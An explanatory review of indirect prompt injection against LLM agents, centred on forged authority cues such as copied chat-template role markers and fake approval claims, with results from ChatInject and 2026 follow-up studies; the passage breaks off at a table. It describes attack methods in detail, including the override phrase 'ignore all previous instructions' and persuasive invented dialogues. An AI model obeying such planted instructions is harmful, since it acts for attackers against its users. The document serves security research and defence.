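# Forged authority cues in messages to LLM agents: measured effects on compliance

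## How an agent tells who is speaking, and how a cue's effect is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. An LLM agent is an LLM with tools, such as a file reader, a web browser or a payment system, and some freedom to choose which to use. It takes instructions from the company that deploys it and the person who uses it. It also reads a lot of text whose writers have no right to instruct it, such as web pages, emails, program output and messages from other agents. Anyone who can write to one of those sources can plant an instruction there, a technique security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

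An attacker can plant an instruction with or without a forged authority cue, which is any feature of a message that falsely suggests it comes from, or has the approval of, someone entitled to instruct the agent. For example, the attacker might copy the format of a system prompt (the standing instructions that the deploying company writes) or add a false claim that an administrator has already approved the instruction. How much such a cue raises compliance has to be measured by experiment, and it varies a good deal from model to model.

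### The agent loop

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an agent's work as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a human. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, explains the mechanics. A system or developer message lists the available tools, and the model calls a tool by writing a message addressed to it. The application then runs the tool, appends the output to the conversation as a new message, and runs the model again on the longer conversation. The loop stops when the model writes a message that hands control back.

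On each pass, the model receives the whole conversation, including the system prompt, the user's request and the latest tool result, as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has no separate input for trusted instructions, and it generates its next action as a continuation of the whole sequence.

Messages from other agents enter the same way. A peer agent is another AI agent in the same system that has no right to instruct the recipient. To deliver its message, the application must paste the text into the recipient's conversation under a role, which labels the speaker. OpenAI lists five roles: system for messages from OpenAI itself, developer for the company that builds the application, user, assistant for the model's own output, and tool. (Most other model developers combine the first two into one system role, as does the rest of this discussion.) The list has no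 role for a peer agent, but OpenAI describes the user role as partly a catch-all for data that the application wants to provide. A builder who relays peer messages therefore has to choose between the tool role and the user role, and the choice affects how much weight the recipient should formally give the messages.

### Chat templates and role markers

A chat template is the fixed format that turns a conversation into one token sequence. Its role markers are the strings that show where each turn begins and ends.

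In an invented example, a company deploys an agent to handle supplier invoices, and its system prompt forbids any change to payment details without the user's approval. A user asks for a summary of one invoice, and the agent calls a file reader, which returns the document. A generic template renders this exchange as a series of turns, with markers showing where each speaker's turn starts and ends. The system turn comes first and contains the company's rules, followed by the user's turn with the request, the assistant's turn with the call to the file reader, and the tool's turn with the full text of the invoice. The template then adds a marker that opens a new assistant turn, and the model continues from there.

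An agent can tell the company's rules from the supplier's invoice only by the markers and the order of the turns. Suppose the supplier ends the invoice with a request that the agent record a new bank account. The request is inside the tool's turn, where it has no authority. But if the supplier also types, just before the request, copies of the markers that close the tool's turn and open a system turn, the request appears to be in a new system turn from the company.

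A copied role marker matches the real one only if it becomes the same tokens. Developers commonly reserve a single control token for each role marker. The software that converts text into tokens determines whether the same characters in a document become that reserved token or several ordinary word pieces that spell it out.

The application has reliable information about where each message came from, and OpenAI specifies that the application always sets a message's role and the model never does. But the model receives the role only as tokens in the sequence, and it has to learn in training what they mean. According to Lambert (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train language models after the first stage, models learn the format during instruction fine-tuning, when they practise on example requests and answers. An agent thus learns to follow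 role boundaries, but the format does not enforce them in the way that an operating system denies a program access to a protected file.

### Whom the agent should obey

Developers try to strengthen the habit by training models on an instruction hierarchy, the rule that system instructions outrank user instructions and that tool output has no authority of its own. In *ChatInject*, a study of forged chat templates, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) trace the idea to work from 2024 and give the order as system, user, assistant, tool output. OpenAI later reported that models trained on instruction-hierarchy tasks became more robust to injections in tool output. In March 2026, the company explained that each instruction needs an authority level because instructions come from several sources and can conflict.

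OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority, from root (rules that nobody can override) through system, developer and user down to guideline. Below these is a category labelled "No Authority", which covers tool messages, the assistant's own earlier messages, and any quoted or untrusted text inside other messages. This category matters for planted instructions because, if tool output merely had the lowest rank, an instruction in a web page would apply as long as it contradicted nothing above it. The model should look for instructions only in the *Model Spec* and in the unquoted plain text of system, developer and user messages. It should ignore instructions anywhere else unless an instruction with proper authority delegates authority to them.

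Delegation is an exception. A user who asks an agent to work through a checklist in a file gives the checklist some of the user's own authority, so the agent is right to follow it. An experiment on forged cues must therefore ensure that nobody in the scenario has delegated authority to the source of the planted text. Otherwise the experimenter may count correct behavior as failure.

This wording on tool output dates from the edition of 27 October 2025, but it remains a fair statement of what OpenAI wants. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new edition on 29 October 2026, reorganised around five values that include faithfulness to human intent. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the changes affect the chain of command, OpenAI's name for its ordering of instructions; they seem minor. The blogger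 thezvi compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". He noted two nearby changes: the rule on controlling side effects moved from root level to user level, and manipulation by third parties got its own heading in the list of risks.

Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), reaches a similar position but starts from those on whose behalf the model acts, whom it calls principals. These are Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals who build on its models) and users. Tool results, documents and search results are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information, not as commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, for example, Claude should not follow them directly but should take into account that the email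 contains them when it acts on its principals' guidance. This approach leaves more to judgment than OpenAI's default of ignoring such text, but both lead the model to refuse a planted request to move money.

Askell and Carlsmith cover other agents more explicitly than the *Model Spec*'s list of roles does. When one instance of Claude directs several subagents, it acts as their operator or user, and they may treat its instructions accordingly. It treats whatever they send back as conversational input, not as instructions. An agent outside this arrangement, such as one negotiating for the other party to a deal, is a non-principal. Claude owes it courtesy but has no duty to follow its instructions.

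They also cover claims of authority. Claude should assume by default that Anthropic is not taking part in the conversation, and should distrust any unverified message that claims to come from the company. If text in the user's turn claims to come from the operator or Anthropic, and nothing verifies it, Claude should be wary of giving it more than a user's level of trust. Requests that make the model more careful are an exception. If a supposed operator note asks Claude to stop swearing, Claude doesn't need to check the source, because it would follow that request from a user anyway. Compliance with a forged message is therefore informative only when the sender's real position would not justify the request.

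For OpenAI's models, the same result follows from the category of the message. If a tool result has no authority, neither does a sentence inside it that claims an administrator's approval. Under both sets of rules, an agent makes an error if it performs an otherwise unauthorised action because a tool result or a peer message seems official. The experiments make sense when read against this standard of correct behaviour.

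The *Model Spec* sets a standard for how models should behave. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect it, and Infobae reports the same caveat for the October 2026 edition. Askell and Carlsmith likewise allow that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution.

### Four kinds of forged cue

An attacker can fake authority at different points in a message, and results for one kind of cue may not hold for another. The table lists four kinds, each with the control message a fair test would need.

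| Cue | What the attacker adds | The same message without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Copied role markers | Strings that close the current turn and open one with more authority | The identical request with the markers taken out |
| Imitation of a role's style | Phrasing typical of a system prompt, a user or the model's own reasoning, with no markers | The identical request in the ordinary style of a document or tool result |
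| Verbal claim of permission or office | A statement that someone has approved the action, or that the writer holds some post | The identical request with the statement left out |
| Title or credential on the sender | A label such as a job title, a certificate or a coordinating role next to the sender's name | The identical message from a sender with a neutral label |

Copied markers exploit the message format. If they succeed, the model treats text from the tool's turn as if it were in the system's or the user's turn. A verbal claim can work without blurring that boundary, since the model may recognize that the sentence is in a tool result and still act on it. Imitated style lies somewhere between the two, since it neither breaks the format nor claims permission. A title is separate from the request and may be true, but an agent can be the coordinator and still lack permission for the action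 it requests. Security engineers distinguish authentication, which proves who the sender is, from authorization, which permits the requested action, because proving identity does not grant permission.

The distinctions also matter for defence, because an application can strip copied markers out of tool results before they reach the model. Such a filter won't remove an ordinary English sentence about an administrator's approval, since legitimate documents contain similar sentences.

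Attackers can combine a copied marker, an official tone and a claim of approval in one message. Such a message may be very effective, but it is of little use for determining which cue made the agent comply.

### The cue effect

The cue effect is the compliance rate when a request includes the cue minus the rate when the same request doesn't, in percentage points. Measuring it requires a matched comparison, in which the two messages differ only in the feature under study. If the version with the cue is also longer, more urgent or clearer about which tool to use, the difference between the two rates combines the effects of all these changes.

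In an invented example, an experimenter runs 100 cases with a plain planted request, and the agent complies in 20. The experimenter then adds a false claim of approval to the same 100 requests, and the agent complies in 50. The cue effect is 50 minus 20, or 30 percentage points. The same result is also a 150% rise, or 2.5 times the original compliance. Both descriptions are correct, but they sound more dramatic, and they make small changes look large when the baseline is low. A move from 1 case to 4 is only 3 percentage points but would count as a fourfold increase.

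Some of any such difference is due to chance. If the two sets of 100 cases were independent, the usual approximation would give a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100), or about 6.4 points, and a 95% interval from roughly 17 to 43 points. Running the same cases both ways usually narrows this interval. If the cue turned 32 refusals into compliance and 2 cases of compliance into refusal, the net gain would still be 30, but the standard error of the paired difference would be 5 points and the interval would run from about 20 to 40. Pairing also reveals the two cases in which the cue backfired, which the totals don't show.

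If the agent complies with the plain request in 98 of 100 cases, a cue can raise compliance by at most 2 points. Even a cue that produced compliance in every remaining case would seem to have almost no effect, and 100 cases would be too few to distinguish that effect from noise. In the first example, the cue raised the odds of compliance from 20:80 to 50:50, a fourfold increase. A cue that is equally strong by this measure would raise compliance from 98% to about 99.5%, a gain of 1.5 points instead of 30.

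A ceiling is a baseline so near 100% that a cue has no room to raise compliance. A floor is a baseline so near zero that a cue that makes the agent more suspicious has no room to lower it. A null result at a ceiling is therefore almost no evidence about the cue, though it may be alarming that the agent complies without any show of authority. Zero compliance both with and without the cue is ambiguous too, because the agent may recognize the cue as forged, or the request may be so outlandish that no cue would make the agent comply. Informative experiments use requests that the agent grants some of the time.

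### What counts as compliance

Much of the evidence comes from two 2024 benchmarks that score compliance differently. In InjecAgent, by Zhan and colleagues, the agent receives a tool result containing a planted instruction, and the attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool in the next step. The scenarios cover direct harm and data theft. In AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, the agent works through a user's whole task in a setting such as banking, travel booking or workplace chat on Slack, and the attack succeeds only if the agent has reached the planted goal by the end. In both, the attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack succeeds. On AgentDojo, Chang and colleagues also record utility under attack, the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent still completes correctly.

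The two scores can differ widely for the same model. In plain-text attacks with no forged markers, Chang and colleagues measured a success rate of 50.1% against Meta's Llama-4-Maverick on InjecAgent and 1.0% on AgentDojo. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had a lower rate on InjecAgent (8.5%) than on AgentDojo (17.5%). The benchmarks differ in their scenarios as well as their scoring, so no single explanation will cover both models. For Llama-4, competence is probably part of it. With no attack present, it completed only 22.8% of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks, and an agent that can't complete its user's tasks will often fail at an attacker's too. A low attack success rate on a full task may reflect weakness as easily as caution, so it is best read alongside the utility score. Success rates for 2024 models are now only of historical interest, but researchers still use the benchmarks because they can test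 different attacks on the same cases.

The plain-text attack that Chang and colleagues use as a baseline already puts an attention-grabbing prefix in front of the planted instruction. Their forged version keeps both parts, but wraps the prefix in system markers and the instruction in user markers. Average success on InjecAgent rises from 15.13% to 45.90%, so the markers add about 31 points to a message that already has the prefix. They might add less to a bare request, if part of their effect comes from giving the prefix the authority of a system prompt. They might also add more, if the prefix had already succeeded in the easiest cases or made some models less likely to comply. Separating the two effects would require four versions of each message: the request alone, the request with the prefix, the request with the markers, and the request with both.

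## ChatInject: forged chat templates in tool results, tested on nine models

*ChatInject*, which Chang and colleagues released in September 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, compares four kinds of attack. Each uses either plain text or a forged chat template, and contains either a single instruction or an invented conversation that leads up to one.

An earlier paper, *ChatBug* (Jiang et al., 2024), reported that a user could get past a model's safety training by sending input that departed from the chat template the model had learned. That attack is a jailbreak, in which the user tries to obtain something the model's developer forbids. In *ChatInject*, the forged turns come from a third party, and the user has done nothing wrong.

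### The four versions and the nine models

In the single-instruction pair, the attention-grabbing prefix is a command to ignore all previous instructions. The forged version keeps the wording and puts the prefix in a system turn, which makes the comparison nearly matched. The worked example for Alibaba's Qwen-3 instead puts the prefix in an assistant turn, and it ends by opening another assistant turn that contains an empty reasoning block. The forged message may therefore also lead the model to act as if it had finished reasoning.

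For the dialogue versions, Chang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write a seven-turn conversation around each request. A supposed user explains why the action is necessary and breaks it into harmless-looking steps, and a supposed assistant agrees to take it alongside the original task. In one example, the agent reads a landlord's letter that has a conversation inserted in the middle, about a colleague who works remotely and needs a link to a file. The researchers checked every dialogue by hand for missing steps and contrived stories.

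The plain dialogue also contains forged authority cues, so it is not a neutral control. It labels the speakers in ordinary words, such as "User:", and opens with a fake system message claiming that the user has made an additional request. The template version contains the same sentences, so the difference between the two dialogues measures how much the copied markers add to the effect of a cruder forgery.

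Six of the models have open weights: Qwen3-235B-A22B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick, GLM-4.5 from Z.ai, Kimi-K2 from Moonshot AI, and xAI's Grok-2. Their templates are public, so the researchers could copy the markers exactly. The other three are closed models with secret templates: OpenAI's GPT-4o, xAI's Grok-3, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers attacked these with markers from open models' templates. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025.

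The experiments used 1,054 cases from InjecAgent and 389 from AgentDojo's Slack, travel and banking settings. Chang and colleagues accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to the companies hosting the models. They set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most probable next token. The hosts' software determined how each copied marker was converted into tokens, which matters for explaining the effect but not for detecting it.

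### Results for a single instruction

The table gives attack success rates in percent for the six open models, each attacked with its own template. The cue effects are in percentage points.

| Model | InjecAgent: plain | Forged | Cue effect | AgentDojo: plain | Forged | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 8.5 | 39.4 | +30.9 | 17.5 | 54.8 | +37.3 |
| GPT-oss | 0.0 | 14.2 | +14.2 | 0.3 | 51.4 | +51.1 |
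| Llama-4 | 50.1 | 79.4 | +29.3 | 1.0 | 17.2 | +16.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 57.3 | +57.3 | 0.3 | 20.3 | +20.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.7 | 67.4 | +51.7 | 5.9 | 29.3 | +23.4 |
| Grok-2 | 16.5 | 17.7 | +1.2 | 6.1 | 19.3 | +13.2 |
| Average | 15.13 | 45.90 | +30.8 | 5.18 | 32.05 | +26.9 |

The forged template raised average attack success on AgentDojo from 5.18% to 32.05%, nearly as large a gain in percentage points as on InjecAgent. The effect varied widely by model. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 carried out none of the 1,054 plain requests but about 600 of the forged ones, so a developer who tested it only with plain text would have concluded that it was immune. Grok-2 went from 16.5% (95% interval 14.4% to 18.9%) to 17.7% (15.6% to 20.2%) on the same benchmark, so the forged template may have had no effect on it.

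GLM-4.5 may have scored zero on the plain attack because it recognized the order to ignore all previous instructions, the best-known phrase in prompt injection. A model that has learned to refuse at that phrase would score zero however it responded to a politer request. The 57 points might then partly measure how well the markers compensate for an easily recognized phrase.

The choice of benchmark also changes which model seems most vulnerable. The attack success rate against GPT-oss rose 14 percentage points on InjecAgent and 51 on AgentDojo, where successful attacks increased from 1 to 200 out of 389. Against GLM-4.5, the rate rose 57 points on InjecAgent but only 20 on AgentDojo.

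Some figures differ between the paper's tables. Llama-4's success rate with its native template on AgentDojo is 17.2% in the main results and 19.0% in the results on transfer between models, a gap of 7 cases. For Grok-2 on InjecAgent, the plain and forged rates are 16.5% and 17.7% in one table and 16.4% and 16.6% in the other, so a doubtful effect of 1.2 points falls to 0.2. The paper doesn't explain these differences. They could come from separate runs, since hosted models can give different answers to the same input even at temperature zero. None is large enough to affect the averages much.

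Chang and colleagues looked for a mechanism in the models' attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one. In conversations from InjecAgent, they compared the weight on the user's instruction with the weight on the attacker's. With the forged template, the attacker's share of the combined weight rose from 47.4% to 54.5% in Qwen-3 and from 48.6% to 67.9% in GPT-oss. Both shifts are in the expected direction, but their sizes don't match the attack results. GPT-oss had the larger shift but less than half of Qwen-3's cue effect on InjecAgent.

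Forging more of the agent's own format usually made the attack stronger. One variant added the beginning of a tool call to the forged turns. Across the five models whose templates have suitable markers, the average attack success rate rose from 51.5% to 58.8% on InjecAgent and from 34.6% to 43.4% on AgentDojo, although the rate for GPT-oss fell 4 points on AgentDojo. The addition repeats the attacker's request and, on InjecAgent, names the right tools, so some of the gain may come from a clearer instruction.

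### Adding an invented dialogue

| Model | InjecAgent: plain dialogue | Forged | Cue effect | AgentDojo: plain dialogue | Forged | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 10.7 | 65.9 | +55.2 | 60.9 | 80.5 | +19.6 |
| GPT-oss | 0.1 | 16.9 | +16.8 | 3.6 | 55.5 | +51.9 |
| Llama-4 | 16.6 | 88.3 | +71.7 | 1.8 | 11.1 | +9.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.1 | 71.5 | +71.4 | 17.5 | 48.1 | +30.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 17.2 | 61.0 | +43.8 | 12.3 | 13.9 | +1.6 |
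| Grok-2 | 1.6 | 10.4 | +8.8 | 23.7 | 24.7 | +1.0 |
| Average | 7.7 | 52.3 | +44.6 | 20.0 | 39.0 | +19.0 |

(The paper prints Grok-2's gain on InjecAgent as 18.8 points, but the two rates differ by 8.8.)

Chang and colleagues describe the dialogue and the template as a strong synergy. Averaged over both benchmarks, dialogues succeed 13.8% of the time in plain text and 45.6% in the template, a cue effect of about 32 points. The average cue effect for a single instruction is about 29 points, so combining the dialogue and the template adds only about 3 points. That figure averages opposite results, since the template adds more to a dialogue than to a single instruction on InjecAgent (45 points against 31) but less on AgentDojo (19 against 27).

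The reversal comes largely from the plain dialogues, which are invented conversations with the speakers' names typed out as ordinary words. On InjecAgent they do worse than the plain instruction, mostly because Llama-4's compliance falls from 50.1% to 16.6%. On AgentDojo they do much better, and Qwen-3 accounts for about half of the improvement. It carries out 60.9% of the requests in a plain dialogue, compared with 17.5% of the plain instructions. It complies about as often with a single instruction in the forged template's copied markers (54.8%).

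This result also limits the paper's claim that the forged template beats both plain attacks on every model. The claim holds when the forged and plain messages have the same content, although the gains for Kimi-K2 and Grok-2 on AgentDojo are small enough to be chance. It fails for Qwen-3 and Grok-2 on AgentDojo when the content differs, because a plain dialogue does better than a forged instruction. A forged dialogue can also do worse than a forged instruction. Kimi-K2's rate on AgentDojo falls from 29.3% with the instruction to 13.9% with the dialogue.

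The number of turns in the dialogue made little difference to attack success, though longer dialogues left the agent less likely to finish the user's task. Among four persuasion techniques, time pressure and the threat of social punishment generally worked better than endorsement by an authority, and negotiation generally worked worst. This suggests that once the attacker has forged the roles, urgency can be more effective than a verbal appeal to authority.

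GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, so they may not resemble what a human attacker would write. As a check, the researchers had GPT-4.1 adapt human-written jailbreak dialogues to prompt injection. Against Qwen-3 on AgentDojo, the adapted dialogues succeeded in 76.3% of cases, compared with 80.5% for the fully synthetic ones. Against GLM-4.5, the rates were 27.5% and 48.1%.

### One model's template against another

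An attacker often won't know which model runs an agent, so Chang and colleagues tested seven chat templates against all nine models, with a few pairings missing. Six of the templates came from the six open models, and the seventh came from Google's open Gemma-3.

Messages in the wrong template also serve as a control, since they have the same words as messages in the right template and a similar amount of odd formatting. If only the right template raises compliance, odd formatting in general can't be the cause. Each of the six open models was most vulnerable to its own template on both benchmarks. The contrast is sharpest for GLM-4.5, which complied on InjecAgent in 57.2% of cases with its own template and in at most 0.3% with any other.

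Using another model's template can push compliance below the plain-text rate. Llama-4 follows 50.1% of plain-text requests on InjecAgent and 79.3% in its own template, but 14.0% in GLM-4.5's. The other five foreign templates also lower its rate. Across the open models, a foreign template reduced compliance in 21 of 35 pairings on InjecAgent, sometimes by a fraction of a point, and raised it in 25 of 34 on AgentDojo. Unfamiliar markers might make an attack easier to recognise or might garble it, and the experiment can't distinguish which.

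The next table has the results for the closed models. Each cell gives the success rate on InjecAgent and then on AgentDojo, in percent.

| Template | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain text) | 9.6 / 6.4 | 2.3 / 8.2 | 1.4 / 8.2 |
| Qwen-3 | 31.7 / 27.3 | 29.8 / 33.2 | 27.4 / 10.1 |
| GPT-oss | 23.6 / 40.1 | 7.5 / 10.8 | 14.3 / 2.6 |
| Llama-4 | 3.2 / 9.8 | 8.8 / 19.5 | 6.8 / 1.3 |
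| GLM-4.5 | 2.3 / 5.4 | 2.4 / 19.0 | 7.8 / 2.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 22.9 / 31.4 | 21.7 / 22.6 | 14.5 / 7.3 |
| Grok-2 | 0.7 / 2.6 | 19.7 / 37.0 | 9.9 / 1.5 |
| Gemma-3 | 3.9 / 7.2 | 50.9 / 30.3 | 20.2 / 10.3 |

Keeping a model's chat template secret is therefore weak protection. Qwen-3's template raises GPT-4o's compliance rate on InjecAgent from 9.6% to 31.7%, and every template raises Grok-3's rate on both benchmarks, though in one case by only a tenth of a point. All seven templates raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on InjecAgent, where Gemma-3's adds 18.8 points (misprinted in the paper as 8.8). On AgentDojo, five of the seven lower it. The drop with Kimi-K2's template could be due to chance, but the other four drops are too large for that.

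Chang and colleagues suggest that closed models use templates similar to those of their open relatives. On AgentDojo, the relative's template is the most effective against each closed model: GPT-oss's against GPT-4o, Grok-2's against Grok-3, and Gemma-3's against Gemini. For Gemini, though, the gain over plain text is only 2.1 points, well within chance. The pattern does not hold on InjecAgent, where Qwen-3's template works best against both GPT-4o and Gemini, and Gemma-3's works best against Grok-3, at 50.9%.

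### Does similarity to the native template predict success?

The researchers' general explanation is that a foreign template works better the more it resembles the target model's own. To measure resemblance, they joined each template's markers into one string, ran it through a model, and averaged the vectors in the model's last layer. They then compared these averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They did this with smaller relatives of Qwen-3, GPT-oss and Llama-4, and reported that attacks on AgentDojo tended to succeed more often when the templates were more similar.

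For Qwen-3, the paper ranks the other templates from most to least similar as Kimi-K2, GPT-oss, Llama-4, GLM-4.5 and Grok-2. Their success rates on AgentDojo follow nearly the same order, at 47.0%, 36.0%, 27.3%, 15.4% and 19.2%, with only the last two swapped. On InjecAgent, Kimi-K2's template succeeds 35.8% of the time, but the other four succeed 3.0%, 4.1%, 3.2% and 3.1% of the time, all below the plain-text rate of 8.6%. Similarity seems to help on this benchmark only above some threshold.

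Kimi-K2's template may also succeed for a simpler reason, which is that it closes a turn with the same string as Qwen-3's. An exact copy of one marker could matter more than a general resemblance. A shared string can't fully explain the results, though, because GPT-oss's template has no such string in common with Qwen-3's and still doubles Qwen-3's compliance on AgentDojo.

A further test supports the researchers. When they rewrote the markers with look-alike characters from other alphabets, similarity dropped below that of any foreign template, and success on AgentDojo fell back to about the plain-text rate. Qwen-3 went from 54.8% to 17.5% and GPT-oss from 51.4% to 0.3%. (The change affects both the marker's text and its tokens, so it can't show which of them carries the effect.)

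The evidence suggests that template similarity roughly predicts attack transfer on the models where the researchers measured it. It does not support their further suggestion that high transfer is a sign of similar templates. Nobody outside the companies can check the closed models' templates, so inferring similarity from an attack's success and then explaining that success by similarity would be circular.

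Chang and colleagues' explanation for Grok-2 is weaker. Its template has only a light separator followed by the speaker's name in ordinary words, and they argue that forging such thin markers conveys little authority. That would fit the 1-point effect on InjecAgent. But on AgentDojo, the same markers raise Grok-2's compliance from 6.1% to 19.3%. This 13-point gain is close to the 16 points for Llama-4, whose markers are explicit. GPT-oss also has explicit markers, and it gains only 14 points on InjecAgent. Grok-2's template also raises Grok-3's compliance on AgentDojo from 8.2% to 37.0%, more than any other template does. Thin markers may contribute to Grok-2's resistance, but Grok-2 is the only one of the six models with this kind of template, and it differs from the others in many other ways.

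Attackers can also succeed without knowing the target model's template. Messages that combined the markers of several models worked better than the plain attack on all three models tested this way.

### What happens to the user's own task

A successful attack often keeps the agent from completing the user's task. With no attack, the six open models complete an average of 63.5% of the legitimate tasks on AgentDojo. The plain instruction reduces this to 46.4% and the forged one to 32.6%. Qwen-3 falls from 80.7% with no attack to 50.9% with the plain instruction and 28.3% with the forged one. The plain instruction barely affects Kimi-K2, which still completes 71.5% of the tasks, but the forged one reduces this to 35.0%. The dialogues include an explicit request to complete the original task as well, but the average with a forged dialogue is still only 36.9%.

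The plain attack succeeded against GPT-oss in only one of 389 cases, but it cut the agent's completion of legitimate tasks from 66.7% to 19.6%. According to Chang and colleagues, the agent repeatedly made unnecessary tool calls and then stopped too early.

The closed models generally preserve more of the user's work, but Gemini 2.5 Pro shows a milder version of the same problem. GPT-oss's template lowers the attacker's success rate from 8.2% to 2.6%, but it also lowers completion of the user's tasks from 76.9% to 67.1%, so Gemini does not simply ignore the unfamiliar markers. GPT-4o comes closer to ignoring them with Grok-2's template, which lowers the attacker's success rate and slightly raises completion of the user's tasks compared with the plain attack.

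A carefully written system prompt doesn't seem to explain the closed models' advantage. The researchers gave Qwen-3 and GLM-4.5 the system prompt Anthropic publishes for Claude. Under the forged attack, Qwen-3's completion rate rose from 28.3% to 32.4% and GLM-4.5's fell from 67.9% to 65.8%.

### Defences

Chang and colleagues tested five defences on Qwen-3 and Grok-3. Three change the prompt. The first encloses tool output in delimiters and tells the model not to obey anything inside them, the second repeats the user's request after the tool output, and the third warns the model against instructions in tool results, including any that imitate a chat template. The other two are detectors that scan tool output before it reaches the agent. One is an open classifier from ProtectAI, and the other is a commercial product, Lakera Guard.

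With any of the prompt-based defences, forged attacks succeeded more often than plain attacks did with no defence. The researchers conclude that these defences are largely ineffective, but their comparison shows only that the defences don't cancel the advantage of a forged template. A defence might reduce forged attacks considerably and still leave them above the undefended plain rate. Even so, it is striking that forged attacks stayed above that rate when the defence was an explicit warning about imitation chat templates.

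The detectors reduced the success of every attack. They stopped dialogues with copied markers more often than the same dialogues in plain text, probably because they react to the markers. A cue that makes the agent more compliant can therefore make the message easier to catch. But the detectors seriously disrupted the user's tasks, since they remove a whole tool result if they flag any part of it, and ProtectAI's classifier raised many false alarms. Filters that match exact markers were also insufficient.

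### Later tests

Studies from 2026 confirm the basic effect but give only indirect evidence about newer models. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built InjecAgent, came closest to a replication in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*. They ran four open models on their own servers, with 400 InjecAgent cases for each type of attack, and put the attacker's request in a forged system turn. Their plain version labels the roles in ordinary words. In cases where the attacker seeks direct harm, GLM-4.5 again complied with none of the plain requests, but with 71.5% of the forged ones. In data theft cases, its compliance rose from 8.0% with the plain version to 92.3% with the forged one.

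GLM-4.5's jump therefore doesn't depend on one research team or one wording of the attack. The template also raised the direct-harm rates of the other three models, which started from higher baselines. Qwen3-8B went from 20.4% to 84.8%, Llama-3.1-8B from 51.6% to 98.2%, and Seed-OSS-36B from 31.1% to 85.0%. But these models also date from 2024 and 2025, and the two 8B models are much smaller than the ones in *ChatInject*.

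Results on closed models vary widely. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) tested forged role delimiters in prompts built with Handlebars, a tool for inserting text into templates. An attack succeeded if the model dropped its task and wrote the attacker's chosen word. This happened in 97% of trials with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 96% with the much newer GPT-4.1 mini, 68% with GPT-4o mini and none with Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models are evidently not always safer, though Haiku's result suggests that developers can make a model resist at least this attack.

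*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 79.76% on AgentDojo for forged templates found by automated search. The attacks were tested against seven closed models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3. This is evidence that the vulnerability outlasted the models tested in *ChatInject*, but a search for the strongest attack doesn't measure how much the forged cue itself changes compliance.

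*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (August 2026) tested DeepSeek's agent software against a related cue, "fake completion", which usually means a false statement that the agent has already finished its task. The attack fully succeeded in 16.6% of runs, compared with 5.5% for an unmodified injection. This 11-point gain is well below most of those in *ChatInject*, but the cue, software and scoring all differ, so the comparison can't show whether forged templates have become less effective.

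## Same text, different tokens: what gives a forged marker its force

An agent could obey a copied role marker because of its text, the characters a person would see in a log, or because of the reserved control token those characters may turn into before the model receives them. *ChatInject* could not separate the two, because its test with look-alike characters changed both at once. In September 2026, Zhan and colleagues kept every character of the attack and changed only the tokens. This removed at least half of the successful attacks on three of four model families.

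### From characters to tokens

A tokenizer is the program that converts text into token ids, the numbers a model takes as input. Most entries in its vocabulary are ordinary word pieces, and a few are reserved for strings such as role markers. With the usual settings, the conversion has four steps:

1. The application fills in the chat template, which produces one long string with the tool result inside it.
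2. The tokenizer searches the string for the text of any reserved marker and replaces each match with that marker's single id.
3. It breaks everything between the matches into ordinary word pieces, each with its own id.
4. The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, for each id, and computes with those vectors alone.

The second step searches the whole string, so a marker that a stranger typed into a document gets the same id as one from the template. If the operator disables that step for the document, the typed marker goes on to the third step and becomes several word pieces. In Qwen3, for example, the twelve-character marker that opens a turn becomes either one reserved token or six word pieces. Both versions convert back into the same text, so a log of the text would not show which one the model received.

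The attacker controls only the characters. The tokenizer runs on the server, so whoever configures the server decides which tokens the characters become. Zhan and colleagues confirmed that vLLM, a common program for serving models, converts a marker inside a tool result into the reserved token.

Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, passed on a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the problem of special tokens in input text to SQL injection, where text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Willison showed that the tokenizer for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini converts the assistant-turn marker into one token id by default and six with a protective option turned on.

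Mistral's *Control Tokens*, a guide from the French model developer, gives security as one reason for having reserved tokens. Mistral's first template used ordinary strings as markers, which any user could type. Its later templates use tokens that exist only as ids, so no typed text should produce them. This protection works only if the tokenizer never converts text into those ids, and developers have not settled on one policy. According to a warning in Qwen's code for its early 7B model, the tokenizer stops with an error if the input contains a special token, unless the developer allows it. In a *tokenization note*, the Qwen team describes an earlier default that treated typed markers as ordinary text. The team calls that default correct but says it conflicted with other usage, which it considers unsafe.

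### Four versions of one attack

Zhan and colleagues sent token ids instead of text to each model. The forged block in the tool result closed the tool's turn, opened a system turn with the attacker's instruction, and reopened a user turn. They tested four versions of the block on InjecAgent.

| Condition | Text | Tokens the model receives |
|---|---|---|
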